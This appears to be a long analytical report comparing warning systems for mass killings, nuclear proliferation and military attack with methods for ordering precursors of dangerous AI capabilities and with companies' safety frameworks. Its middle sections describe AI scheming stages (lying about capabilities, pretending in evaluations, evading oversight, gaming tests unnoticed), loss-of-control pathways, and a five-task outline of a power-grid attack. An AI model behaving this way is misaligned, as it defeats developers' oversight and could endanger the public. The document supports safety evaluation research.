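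The researchers tested the model on past years as if the project had been running since 1994. They compared the resulting 4,169 estimates, each for one country in one year, with 33 new mass killings.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| New mass killings in countries on the top-30 list in the two years before | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| New mass killings in countries with an estimated risk of 4% or more | 71% |
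| False alarms for each mass killing, using the 4% line | About 20 |
| Chance that a random case of mass killing had a higher score than a random case without one | About 85% |

A random list of thirty countries would have caught roughly a fifth of the killings, so the list is much better than guesswork. Still, most of its warnings are false alarms, since a country above the 4 per cent line is about 95 per cent likely to see no new mass killing in the period. The cause is the low base rate. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2019-2020* reports that just over one per cent of countries see a new mass killing in a given year. No threshold that the researchers tried gave more hits than false alarms.

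Some of these false alarms are debatable. The estimate for Sierra Leone stayed above 10 per cent from 1994 to 2003 and at times reached 25 per cent, but no new mass killing began. Even a 25 per cent estimate means that a mass killing probably won't begin, so it is hard to call the forecast wrong. The same applies to the project's December 2025 estimate for India, which The Wire reports as 7.5 per cent by the end of 2026. The scoring is also strict, because a forecast made a year too early counts as an error.

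The model is much better at predicting where killings will happen than when. Risk factors such as infant mortality change slowly, so high-risk periods typically last about five years. None of the strongest predictors is a sign that anybody is planning a killing. Planners therefore can't easily hide them, but the forecast gives no information about the later stages on Stanton's list. Three of the twelve misses, in Somalia in 2007 and Syria in 2011 and 2012, occurred because the researchers lacked the data to make any forecast.

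Back-testing is easier than real forecasting, and the record of real forecasts is short. In The Monkey Cage's *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (2015), the founders reported that Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan had ranked among the highest-risk countries before state-led mass killings began there, but warned that such events were too rare for anyone to grade the forecasts with much confidence. Three new mass killings began between 2015 and the 2020 check, and the top-30 list included two of the countries where they occurred. A later Early Warning Project report adds that Burma ranked 17th in the assessment before the February 2021 coup and the mass killing that followed.

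### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make, so inspectors have something definite to watch. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs checks, called safeguards, to verify that states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons are not diverting material from reactors and fuel plants.

The IAEA's basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The IAEA uses this unit to set two goals. The quantity goal is to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over an accounting period, even a little at a time. The timeliness goal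 is to be able to rule out a sudden diversion within a period that depends on how close the material already is to being usable in a weapon.

| Starting material | Time to turn it into metal parts for a bomb |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of these, such as oxides, and some mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
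| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

These conversion times assume that the state already has the factories it needs, has rehearsed the process and has built the rest of the bomb. The time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time under these assumptions, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Like the hospital score NEWS, the scheme therefore calls for more frequent checks as the danger gets closer, but its intervals follow from physics and engineering.

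Breakout time is a related measure that governments use in negotiations. It is the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb with the stock and machines it already has:

breakout time = enrichment work needed ÷ enrichment work the plant can do per day

Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units. Suppose a plant can do 25,000 units a year, or about 68 a day. To produce 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90 per cent, it would need about 5,400 units, or 78 days, starting from natural uranium. Starting from ordinary reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent, it would need only about 1,200 units, or 18 days. (These figures are for waste containing 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the first case and 0.7 per cent in the second.) Turning the product into metal parts would add one to three weeks.

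The difference arises because natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and most of the work goes into removing the rest. A state that has enriched uranium to 5 per cent has done more than three-quarters of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, although it seems to have barely started on a scale from 0 to 90 per cent. Anyone arranging warning signs in a sequence needs to know how much work separates them as well as their order.

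The official thresholds are open to dispute. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Adopting the lower figure would require inspections about twice as often, which the underfunded agency could hardly afford, so member states treat the number as a political matter. If the lower figure is more accurate, a state could divert enough plutonium for a bomb without reaching the IAEA's threshold.

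Concealment is the larger problem. States can falsify records, borrow material from another site while inspectors are counting, or replace real fuel with dummies. They can also build a secret plant, which even careful accounting at the declared sites won't reveal.

Nuclear inspectors in Iraq accurately monitored the path they expected the country to take, but missed its large secret enrichment programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. They had regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported no diversion, although part of the secret programme was at a research centre they were visiting. One of its enrichment methods, which used giant magnets to separate the isotopes, dated from the Second World War, and few outsiders expected anyone to use it again.

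In response, the IAEA started a reform programme in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. *Safeguards Culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) places the most significant changes to the system after 1991. Inspectors now analyse whole "acquisition paths" without judging whether the state intends to follow them. One such path is to divert used fuel, secretly extract plutonium from it at a declared plant, and convert the plutonium to metal at an unknown site.

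Even now, IAEA safeguards provide limited assurance. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared.

**Iraq in 2003** was the opposite error, a false alarm. The US and British governments argued that Iraq was again pursuing nuclear weapons, citing among other signs its purchase of aluminium tubes that they thought were for centrifuges. IAEA inspectors, who had been back in the country for several months, reported no evidence of a revived programme. The invasion went ahead, and American investigators later found that Iraq had not restarted the programme. National intelligence agencies had raised the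 false alarm, while the inspectors' measurements had pointed to the right conclusion. The 1991 miss probably contributed to the error, because analysts had learned that Iraq was good at hiding things and were no longer reassured when inspectors found nothing.

### Warning of military attack

Intelligence agencies have the longest experience with lists of warning signs. Around 1948, American agencies began listing what the Soviet Union would have to do, or would probably do, before starting a war, such as calling up reserves, moving ammunition and alerting its forces. They drew on logic, Soviet military doctrine and Soviet actions in earlier crises. The lists grew long because a single item like mobilization could include a dozen observable actions.

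At first the agencies also sorted the signs into long-range, medium-range and short-range phases. They later largely gave this up because the timing of the signs was so often misleading. Before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, some Soviet units moved to the border in early May and stayed there for more than three months. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet Union completed all its preparations in a few days. Analysts could say what an army had to do before attacking, but the same action might come months or hours beforehand. They also found that even a major crisis produced only a small fraction of the signs on a list, and that the last signs were the hardest to detect in time. This is perhaps the most discouraging precedent for staged warnings, since people with decades of practice largely stopped using the stages even though they kept the list of signs.

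American doctrine still uses looser stages of warning. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes strategic warning of an enemy's general preparations, then "ambiguous" warning from military movements, then "unambiguous" warning in the final days. She recalls a meeting where US officers tried to define "unambiguous" warning and, after more than 90 minutes, agreed less than when they had started.

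Staged warnings can work when people are preparing the harm. American and British agencies warned of the Russian attack on Ukraine three months ahead. Troops then massed at the border, and field hospitals appeared there on 19 February 2022, a few days before the invasion. Copple writes that Germany and France were still taken by surprise because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

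Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor gave the standard account of why warnings fail. She distinguished signals, which are evidence of the coming danger, from noise, the mass of other evidence that points elsewhere or nowhere. Signals are hard to tell from noise until after the attack, when everyone knows what they meant. In Copple's account of the morning of 7 December 1941, radar on Oahu picked up the approaching Japanese aircraft at 7.02, but the officer on duty took them for American bombers due in from the mainland. The Japanese had added to the noise with false radio traffic suggesting that their carriers were still at home.

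Richard Betts put more of the blame on the people who receive warnings. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that major failures come mainly from leaders' psychology and that reorganizing intelligence agencies can't prevent them. In *Surprise Attack*, he gives the example of Stalin, who had abundant warning of the German invasion of 1941 but held back for fear of provoking it. If Betts is right, leaders will often fail to use the better analysis that Wohlstetter's explanation suggests as the remedy.

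**Israel in 1973** supports both of them. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October and killed more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers in the war that followed. Israel's defence depended on reservists, and its plans assumed 48 hours' notice to call them up. Israel knew its response time precisely, but the lead time was a matter of hours, and a partial call-up began only on the morning of the attack.

Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. People later called these assumptions "the Concept". Analysts therefore treated the weapons as a necessary precursor to war. The reasoning rested on good information about Egyptian thinking, but in 1972 President Anwar Sadat changed the plan. He chose a limited crossing of the Suez Canal under the cover of air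 defences, a plan that did not require the weapons Egypt lacked.

Egypt also tried to make its preparations look routine. It held large exercises near the canal every year, so a build-up in the autumn seemed normal. Shortly before the attack, it announced it was sending 20,000 reservists home. On 5 October, Israeli military intelligence circulated a long list of signs that the Egyptian and Syrian armies were ready to attack. By then, most of its senior analysts on the two countries thought war was certain or very likely, but the leaders who relied on its assessments didn't know this.

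Those leaders were also reassured by secret listening devices in Egypt, which they expected to warn them of an attack. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, kept the devices switched off until the last few days and then used them for only a few hours, according to several accounts that he disputed. If so, the lack of warning from them was not evidence that an attack was unlikely.

A false alarm the previous May seems to have made things worse. Reports suggested that Egypt would attack in the middle of that month, and the Israeli army stepped up its preparations. Zeira doubted the reports, and no attack came. According to the usual account, this strengthened his reputation and made people slower to believe similar signs in October. If so, a false alarm helped to cause a miss, the reverse of what happened over Iraq.

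But historians disagree about this story. Many Israelis came to believe that the May attack was real and that their preparations deterred it, which would make the alert a success. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) uses government and military records to reject that view. According to the article, Israeli leaders did not think war was imminent in May, and they mobilized reserves for an Independence Day parade. It also argues that the Concept had already broken down in April, when Libyan Mirage jets and Iraqi Hunters arrived in Egypt and provided the long-range aircraft analysts had been waiting for. The government therefore told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, but people ignored the instruction in the autumn.

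This version is harder to explain as a simple case of crying wolf. In some ways it is more worrying, because it means the agreed indicator appeared six months early, prompted a correct forecast, and still did not lead to adequate preparation. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* against sorting warnings into plain successes and failures, and May 1973 illustrates why.

An American review two months after the 1973 war, which Penney quotes in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, called US intelligence's conclusions "starkly" wrong as well. Israel did not retain the lesson. Copple writes that Israeli intelligence officers dismissed a report on Hamas's plan as "aspirational" fourteen months before the group attacked in October 2023.

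*Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) describes how Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line on 5 October 1973 without waiting for certainty. Those steps were useful and much cheaper than a full mobilization. Copple likewise recommends that war plans in general take effect on ambiguous warning, because unambiguous warning may never arrive.

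### The seven systems compared

| System | What people measure | Past cases | Known mechanism? | Can the subject conceal? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanic alerts | Earthquakes, ground swelling, gas | 194 eruptions in the main study | Yes | No | Advance warning of 38 of 194; about 37% of advance alerts still in force when an eruption began |
| Pandemic phases | Where a virus is and how it spreads | Four pandemics from 1918 to 2009 | Yes, in outline | No, but governments can hide outbreaks | Used once; gave no early warning |
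| NEWS | Six vital signs and use of oxygen | Very many patients | Yes | Rarely | Validated; false alarms are cheap |
| Currency crises | Exchange rates, exports, reserves and other series | Dozens | Partly | Partly, by misreporting reserves | Anticipated some crises of 1997–98 |
| Mass killing | About 30 risk factors | 33 since 1994 | Partly | Plans yes, most risk factors no | 64% in the top 30; about 20 false alarms per killing at the 4% line |
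| Nuclear weapons | Amount, type and location of material | A handful of states | Yes | Yes | Missed Iraq before 1991; intelligence agencies' false alarm in 2003 |
| Military attack | Troops, supplies, communications | Many, but all different | Partly | Yes | Hit in 2022; misses in 1941, 1973 and 2023; no count of false alarms |

AI is well suited to one of these conditions, repeated measurement. Testers can give a model the same task thousands of times and compare the results with those of its predecessor, which is closer to monitoring a hospital patient than to spying on a border. They also don't have to guess what a particular criminal intends, because a test of what a model can do covers anyone who might use it.

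AI is closer to the human cases in that warning signs can be concealed. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, and a company can keep a new model or a bad result secret. Outside testers who see only the models a company chooses to show them are in much the same position as the inspectors in Iraq before 1991.

Another weakness is that nobody understands how skills combine into a dangerous capability as well as physicists understand enrichment. Nuclear inspectors can manage with very few past cases because every path to a bomb depends on a small number of materials that they can weigh. Computing power is the most obvious candidate for such a bottleneck in AI, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that it is a poor guide to danger. A skill that seems indispensable could also turn out to be avoidable, as Egypt's long-range aircraft were once somebody found another way.

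Above all, AI has no recorded catastrophes against which to calibrate warnings. The Early Warning Project had only 33 mass killings, but that was enough to show that most of its alarms would be false. Developers can measure how often models that reach one step of a sequence go on to the next, and how long it takes, if models have already passed both steps. They can't do this for the step from a dangerous capability to severe harm on the scale that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind, because no such harm has happened yet.

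## How are the precursors of a dangerous AI capability identified and ordered?

Because there is no AI catastrophe to study, researchers have to imagine one and reason backwards. They start from a harm, break a pathway to it into tasks, and look for the tasks that stop most people today. They then build a test for each of those tasks and put the tests in order.

Take an attack that cuts off the power to a whole region. In a simplified version, the attackers have five tasks:

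1. Get into the power company's office network.
2. Cross from there into the network that controls the equipment.
3. Work out how the control system operates.
4. Prepare commands that would cut the power.
5. Stay undetected until everything is ready.

Suppose specialists say that most intruders fail at task 3 because few people outside the industry know the equipment. Testers could build a replica of the control system and compare how far a model and an engineer get with it. A model that does as well as the engineer has removed the main obstacle to the attack, while one that does much worse probably can't carry out the attack alone.

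### Choosing the harms

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for choosing "tripwire capabilities", which are capabilities dangerous enough to require strong and possibly costly safeguards. Most of them are therefore closer to danger thresholds than to precursors. Each should have a plausible path to harm, with either a non-trivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The safeguards must also be hard to put in place, since developers could add easy ones as soon as the risk looked plausible. Finally, the capability should be described precisely enough to test, and it should be one that might appear fairly soon.

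The damage has to remain high even after people react to the first incidents, and this excludes some familiar crimes. Banks, for example, might respond to a wave of AI fraud by improving their defences before the losses grew very large. Six abilities made the list:

- advising a non-expert well enough to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- helping states with moderate resources to develop far more damaging weapons of these kinds;
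- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws;
- making professional persuasion much more effective for each dollar spent;
- automating AI research, or greatly accelerating it.

Karnofsky drew up the list after talking to company teams, government AI safety institutes and subject specialists, and after making rough damage estimates with collaborators. He admits that nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of any of these threats, and he thinks the case for the two cyber abilities is probably weaker than for some of the others. (He also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

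He left out some abilities because another should give early warning of them. For example, automated AI research serves as the early warning for automated research in fields such as robotics and surveillance. He expects AI research to be automated first because developers are especially likely to train their models for it, experiments give results quickly, and little of the work needs a physical presence.

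### From a pathway to a test

Pathways to loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct an AI system, are harder to write because people disagree on what counts as the endpoint. Apollo Research found that some definitions already cover failures of current systems while others apply only to highly advanced ones, so it turned to scenarios and sorted the outcomes into three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

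Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) traces how AI systems that do a developer's research could escape the developer's control. The researchers combined published scenarios with their own expertise. They considered only pathways that an AI system carries out itself. Each pathway starts with a highly capable model that is already doing AI research and is inclined to scheme, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't share. Limiting the scope this way keeps the map manageable, but it leaves out pathways in which a person helps the model, so the map gives no warning of those.

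The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how companies turn pathways into tests. The quickest method, a relative capability assessment, takes days and compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment can take a couple of weeks and tests for a skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as practical laboratory work in biology. A threat simulation runs a large part of the attack from beginning to end with harmless substitutes. For a biological weapon, this might be an uplift study in which novices attempt the main steps.

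Companies often begin with cheap methods and move to expensive ones only if the results are worrying. Deciding which score is worrying is difficult. For biological and similar weapons, testers may compare novices using the model with experts who have doctorates, and take it as reassuring if the novices do much worse. This assumes that such novices could not do serious harm, which a threat simulation can help to check.

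Karnofsky suggests starting with a "limit eval", the most demanding test of a dangerous capability that anyone could, in principle, run within a year or so. For the first ability on his list, the test might require the model to guide an amateur all the way through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. Testers can then base easier tests on anything they can argue is a prerequisite for passing the limit eval. A model that passed the limit eval might still be unable to cause harm in the real world, but no practical test would remain to show this. He argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability.

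Evaluators can order tests on several grounds. One is logic, since an AI cannot use a control system before reaching it. Another is developers' incentives, as in the argument about AI research. A third is how hard people find each task, but this is risky, because computers beat the world chess champion well over a decade before they could reliably recognise everyday objects in photographs. Evaluators can also order signs of trouble instead of skills. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels, beginning with level 0, at which nobody has observed any indicator of loss of control in research, testing or production.

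### The zoning taxonomy

Pistillo and Stix use logic to order the precursors. In their zoning taxonomy, the position of each "but for" skill should show what it depends on, what it makes possible and how many steps remain before the red line.

Nuclear event trees, which inspired the zoning taxonomy, begin with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branch at each safeguard according to whether it works. Engineers give each branch a probability and multiply the probabilities along a path that ends in a meltdown to find how likely that path is. The taxonomy keeps the chain of conditions but has no probabilities. Reactor engineers can supply them because they designed the plant and have failure records for its pumps and valves, but nobody has a comparable list of an AI model's components and how often they fail.

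The worked example in the taxonomy is scheming:

| Zone | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reason about itself, about oversight that might apply to it, and about how it and others can affect each other |
| 2 | Achieve goals; reason about the exact oversight that others have over it, about its goals differing from theirs, and about pursuing its goals covertly |
| 3 | Reason that discovery would make success less likely, and that it needs to evade or disable oversight |
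| 4 | Achieve goals covertly; lie about its capabilities; pretend in evaluations to share its developer's goals |
| 5 | Achieve goals covertly and keep up the pretence under strong oversight |
| 6 (red) | Game evaluations without anyone noticing |

For instance, a model can't reason about the need to undermine oversight unless it can already reason that others can affect it. Pistillo and Stix offer the sequence only as an illustration and recommend that later versions link individual skills in a network.

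The two ends of the sequence would make poor triggers. A chatbot that can explain that its developer tests and corrects it already has much of zones 1 and 2, so those zones are too common to serve as a warning, like the first of Stanton's stages of genocide, which every society has reached. At the other end, testers can't detect a model that games tests without anyone noticing. The most useful warnings would have to come from zones 4 and 5, where a model can deceive people but testers can still sometimes catch it.

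The order is also less strict than the "but for" definition requires. If training rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, the model could learn to misreport its work without ever reasoning about oversight. It would then show some zone 4 behaviour without having passed through zone 3. Such a model could still mislead its developer, even though it would not be scheming in the strategic sense.

Developers' own partial lists were shorter. Pistillo and Stix found three for autonomous operation. Google DeepMind listed two components, which were the AI acquiring resources and sustaining extra copies of itself. Anthropic listed eight, including deceiving humans and resisting shutdown, and OpenAI listed seven, including problem solving and self-improvement. All three lists include acquiring resources and self-copying, but otherwise they differ a good deal, and the items don't necessarily depend on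 one another.

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes replacing such lists with a common standard. Developers would agree on a first version through the Frontier Model Forum. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, would then refine it with academics and governments, and companies would adopt it in their safety frameworks. He argues that two observers could reasonably disagree about whether a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon, the phrase in OpenAI's framework, but should find it easier to agree on whether the model has a specific skill.

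Pistillo also lists the objections. Experts may never agree on the precursors, or may agree too late, since an ISO standard usually takes about three years. The list would need constant revision, and defining the existing thresholds better might be simpler. He replies that companies could begin with the parts on which experts already agree and let the formal standard follow. That would help with the delay, but his own example shows how quickly a list can become outdated. OpenAI's December 2023 framework did not cover scheming, and little more than a year later he could cite tests that had found it in the company's o1 model.

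### Canaries

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, look for advances that would make many others possible, rather than for the prerequisites of one harm. They develop a method first described in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), in which experts list the milestones on the way to some major change and draw arrows from each milestone to those it would help achieve. The experts can decide whether an arrow also means that the first milestone is necessary for the second. They then look for the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, and for any with few arrows that are the only way to reach something important.

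In one illustration, about the manipulation of voters, researchers would first interview people who run online political campaigns about what limits their influence. They might hear that people stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. A workshop of language-AI specialists, linguists and evolutionary biologists would then map the advances that could make bots more convincing, and vote where they couldn't agree. Starting with the campaigners is a sensible way to find a bottleneck, because they are the people it holds back.

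The other illustration is AI that performs like an average adult on the mental skills that matter for economic work. Cremer and Whittlestone took their milestones from interviews with 25 experts about the limits of machine learning, then drew the arrows themselves. Three candidates stood out: representing a scene as separate, reusable concepts; flexible memory; and reasoning about things that can't be seen, such as other people's intentions. These are hard to use as warnings without further work, because it would be difficult to say exactly when a model had acquired "flexible memory", for example.

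They recommend a low bar for counting an advance as a canary, because missing an important advance is worse than watching a few harmless ones. They also point out that a good account of which advances lead to dangerous capabilities could help people build those capabilities sooner, a risk that applies to the zoning taxonomy too.

### Why the parts can warn before the whole

If the five tasks in the power attack are independent and a model succeeds at each with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p⁵.

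| Success at each task | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

When the model can do each task half the time, testers who run the whole attack 20 times have a 53 per cent chance of seeing no successes. If they ran each task 20 times instead, they would see about ten successes on each and could track that number from one model to the next, even if the whole attack had never succeeded in testing.

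The table also helps developers choose a trigger. Each task must succeed about 87 per cent of the time for the whole attack to succeed half the time. A developer who set the danger threshold at a 50 per cent success rate for the whole attack, but waited for 90 per cent on every task, would act too late. A rise from 70 to 90 per cent on each task increases the attack's success rate from 17 to 59 per cent, though it may look like ordinary progress.

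In practice the tasks are rarely independent, and a model may be able to retry them. If it can attempt each task three times and failures have no consequences, a success rate of 50 per cent per attempt becomes 87.5 per cent per task, and the chance of completing the whole attack rises from 3 to 51 per cent. If defenders notice failures, the first mistake may end the attack. Suppose instead that half of all power companies are so badly defended that the model succeeds at every task, and that it fails at every task against the rest. It then scores 50 per cent on each task and 50 per cent on the whole attack. Scores on separate tasks are therefore hard to interpret unless testers report how many attempts they allowed and how varied the targets were.

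### Does the model need every skill?

The calculation assumes that the model works alone. Suppose it succeeds 90 per cent of the time at four of the tasks but only 10 per cent of the time at task 3, understanding the control system. The whole attack then succeeds about 7 per cent of the time. If a criminal group hires an engineer who can always do task 3, the figure rises to 66 per cent with the same model, because the model no longer has to do that task.

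The main objection to "but for" precursors is that a model that fails a test for one may still contribute to harm, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes much of this for its own bottleneck assessments. Experts may choose the wrong bottleneck. A model that is poor at thinking up new biological threats could still help with a weapon in ways nobody tested. A model that fails today may also pass with tools released next year. Attackers can also combine a model that has good ideas with one that is good at carrying them out, even when neither would be dangerous alone.

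There may also be another route to the same harm, as there was when Iraq enriched uranium with giant magnets. Karnofsky allows for this in his tripwire for AI research. A model crosses it if it can do the work of a top company's main research teams at a similar cost, or if AI progress becomes dramatically faster than in 2022–2024 by any mechanism. The second condition doesn't require guessing which skills matter, but it gives a later warning because the acceleration has to be under way before anyone can measure it.

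The objection weakens the claim that precursors are necessary, but they are still useful. The claim that an attack requires a skill is much safer than the claim that the model itself must have it, so testers should give the model the tools and human help that real attackers could get. The Frontier Model Forum adds that testers may leave a margin for better techniques and treat a result as valid only for a limited time, since a new tool could invalidate it.

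A model can also pass every separate test and still be unable to combine the skills. In the power attack, it would have to remember what it learned in the office network, choose between routes, and notice when a plan had failed. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a model may do well on narrow tasks and still be ineffective in a realistic setting. Evaluators who took the separate test results as proof of the dangerous capability would then raise a false alarm. They can also miss the capability if they wrongly assume that the model needs a particular skill.

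Threat simulations test the combination directly, but they are too expensive to run on every model. They can overstate the risk, because the organisers supply laboratories and materials that a real attacker might struggle to get. They can also understate it, because a study with few participants may fail to detect help that the model gives. A cheaper check would be to test two or three consecutive tasks together. If a model succeeds at the combined tasks much less often than its scores on the separate tasks would suggest, combining them is itself a bottleneck.

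### Which orderings has anyone checked?

The claim that one skill is strictly necessary for another is easy to refute. If a model consistently fails at the first skill but passes the second, the claimed order is wrong, provided that the testers elicited the model's best performance. For example, if a model couldn't write exploits but could move through a network with stolen passwords, then writing exploits would not be a necessary step towards chaining an attack together.

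An order of difficulty is a looser claim and needs more data. Psychologists call a set of test items a Guttman scale if everyone who passes a hard item also passes all the easier ones. Researchers could check for this pattern in AI by fixing the order in advance, giving every test to a series of models, and counting how often a model passes a harder test but fails an easier one.

The main proposals still rest on judgement. Pistillo and Stix present their zones as an illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone call their own map "far from definitive", and Karnofsky says that further analysis may undermine the case for any of his tripwires. None of them reports testing an ordering on successive models. Cremer and Whittlestone say the only way to learn their method's accuracy is to try it and track its predictions.

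Expert judgement also varies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses interviews in which researchers named milestones that would considerably change their minds about automated AI research. Coding ability comes up in eight of the 22 transcripts that discuss milestones. One participant suggested 10,000 lines of code without an error. Three mentioned a large gain in researchers' productivity, such as a tenfold increase, and two mentioned companies keeping their best models for internal use.

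Several participants cited METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR has measured it on successive models, so it has a track record that most proposed milestones lack. But a rising time horizon shows only that models can complete longer tasks. To test whether it gives early warning of automated research, researchers would have to compare it with a separate measure of how much research the models actually do. For cyber attack and self-replication, testers have given the same graded tasks to successive models, which allows a more direct check of the order of the precursors.

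## How do AI companies and governments turn precursors into levels that require action?

To turn an ordered list of precursors into levels that require action, a company or government has to choose a danger threshold, attach safeguards to it, decide how far below it to start work, and name the people who judge whether a model has reached it. The published schemes agree fairly well about what is dangerous but much less about the other decisions.

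METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of 12 companies. The safeguards in these frameworks typically include security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and limits on what users can do with the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares developers' policies with European requirements, lists a framework for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

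### Where the danger begins

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has two capability levels in each of three areas. A model is High if it makes existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it opens new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a human |
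| Cyber | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because someone could steal it, or it could cause damage on its own, before release.

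Anthropic divides biology at about the same point. Its CB-1 level covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do far more damage. Both companies assume that models will be able to help a novice make a known weapon before they can help an expert develop a new one. That order is plausible, but a model that was very good at designing molecules and bad at explaining laboratory work could reach the second level first.

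For AI research, the companies measure speed. Anthropic's test is a sustained twofold speed-up. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months. AI has to produce an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, or about four weeks. OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator". If it waited three months for confirmation, it would already have three new generations of models. The framework therefore also lets a "leading indicator" trigger the Critical level on its own, which is a research agent better than human scientists.

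Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has a similar pair of critical capability levels. A model reaches one when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other when it can do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar cost.

Anthropic's twofold test should give a warning earlier than OpenAI's fivefold one, but a doubling is harder to establish. Hiring more researchers and buying more chips also speeds up progress, so measuring the AI's contribution requires an estimate of how fast the company would have progressed without it. A 30 per cent error in that estimate could determine whether the AI appears to have doubled the pace, but it hardly matters when the speed-up is fivefold.

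### How far below the danger the trigger sits

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had the most explicit trigger. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 applied to models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree.

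Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from better tools and further training. As a safety buffer, the tests were supposed to give a warning while a model still needed at least six times as much effective compute to reach the next level.

Suppose a model trained with 100 units of effective compute scores just below the trigger. The next test is due at 400 units, and the danger should not arrive before 600. In this worst case, the company finds out while effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before reaching 600 units. With a sixfold test interval, the next test would come at 600 units, leaving no margin. Google DeepMind aimed for a sixfold interval in the first version of its framework, in 2024.

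The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on predicting what a model will be able to do with six times the compute, and nobody could be sure of that in 2023. A new prompting method could also suddenly use up part of the buffer without more training.

Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, before the 2026 rewrite, set a buffer in words. They let the company deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the company had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. A model just short of a threshold met neither condition, so Anthropic would have had to treat it as if it had crossed. Only the company could say how wide this buffer was.

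In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, citing what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. The rewrite changed what the company promises about pausing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, centres on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals with target dates, and on Risk Reports, some of which are subject to outside review. The safety levels that structured the 2023 policy are now in an appendix.

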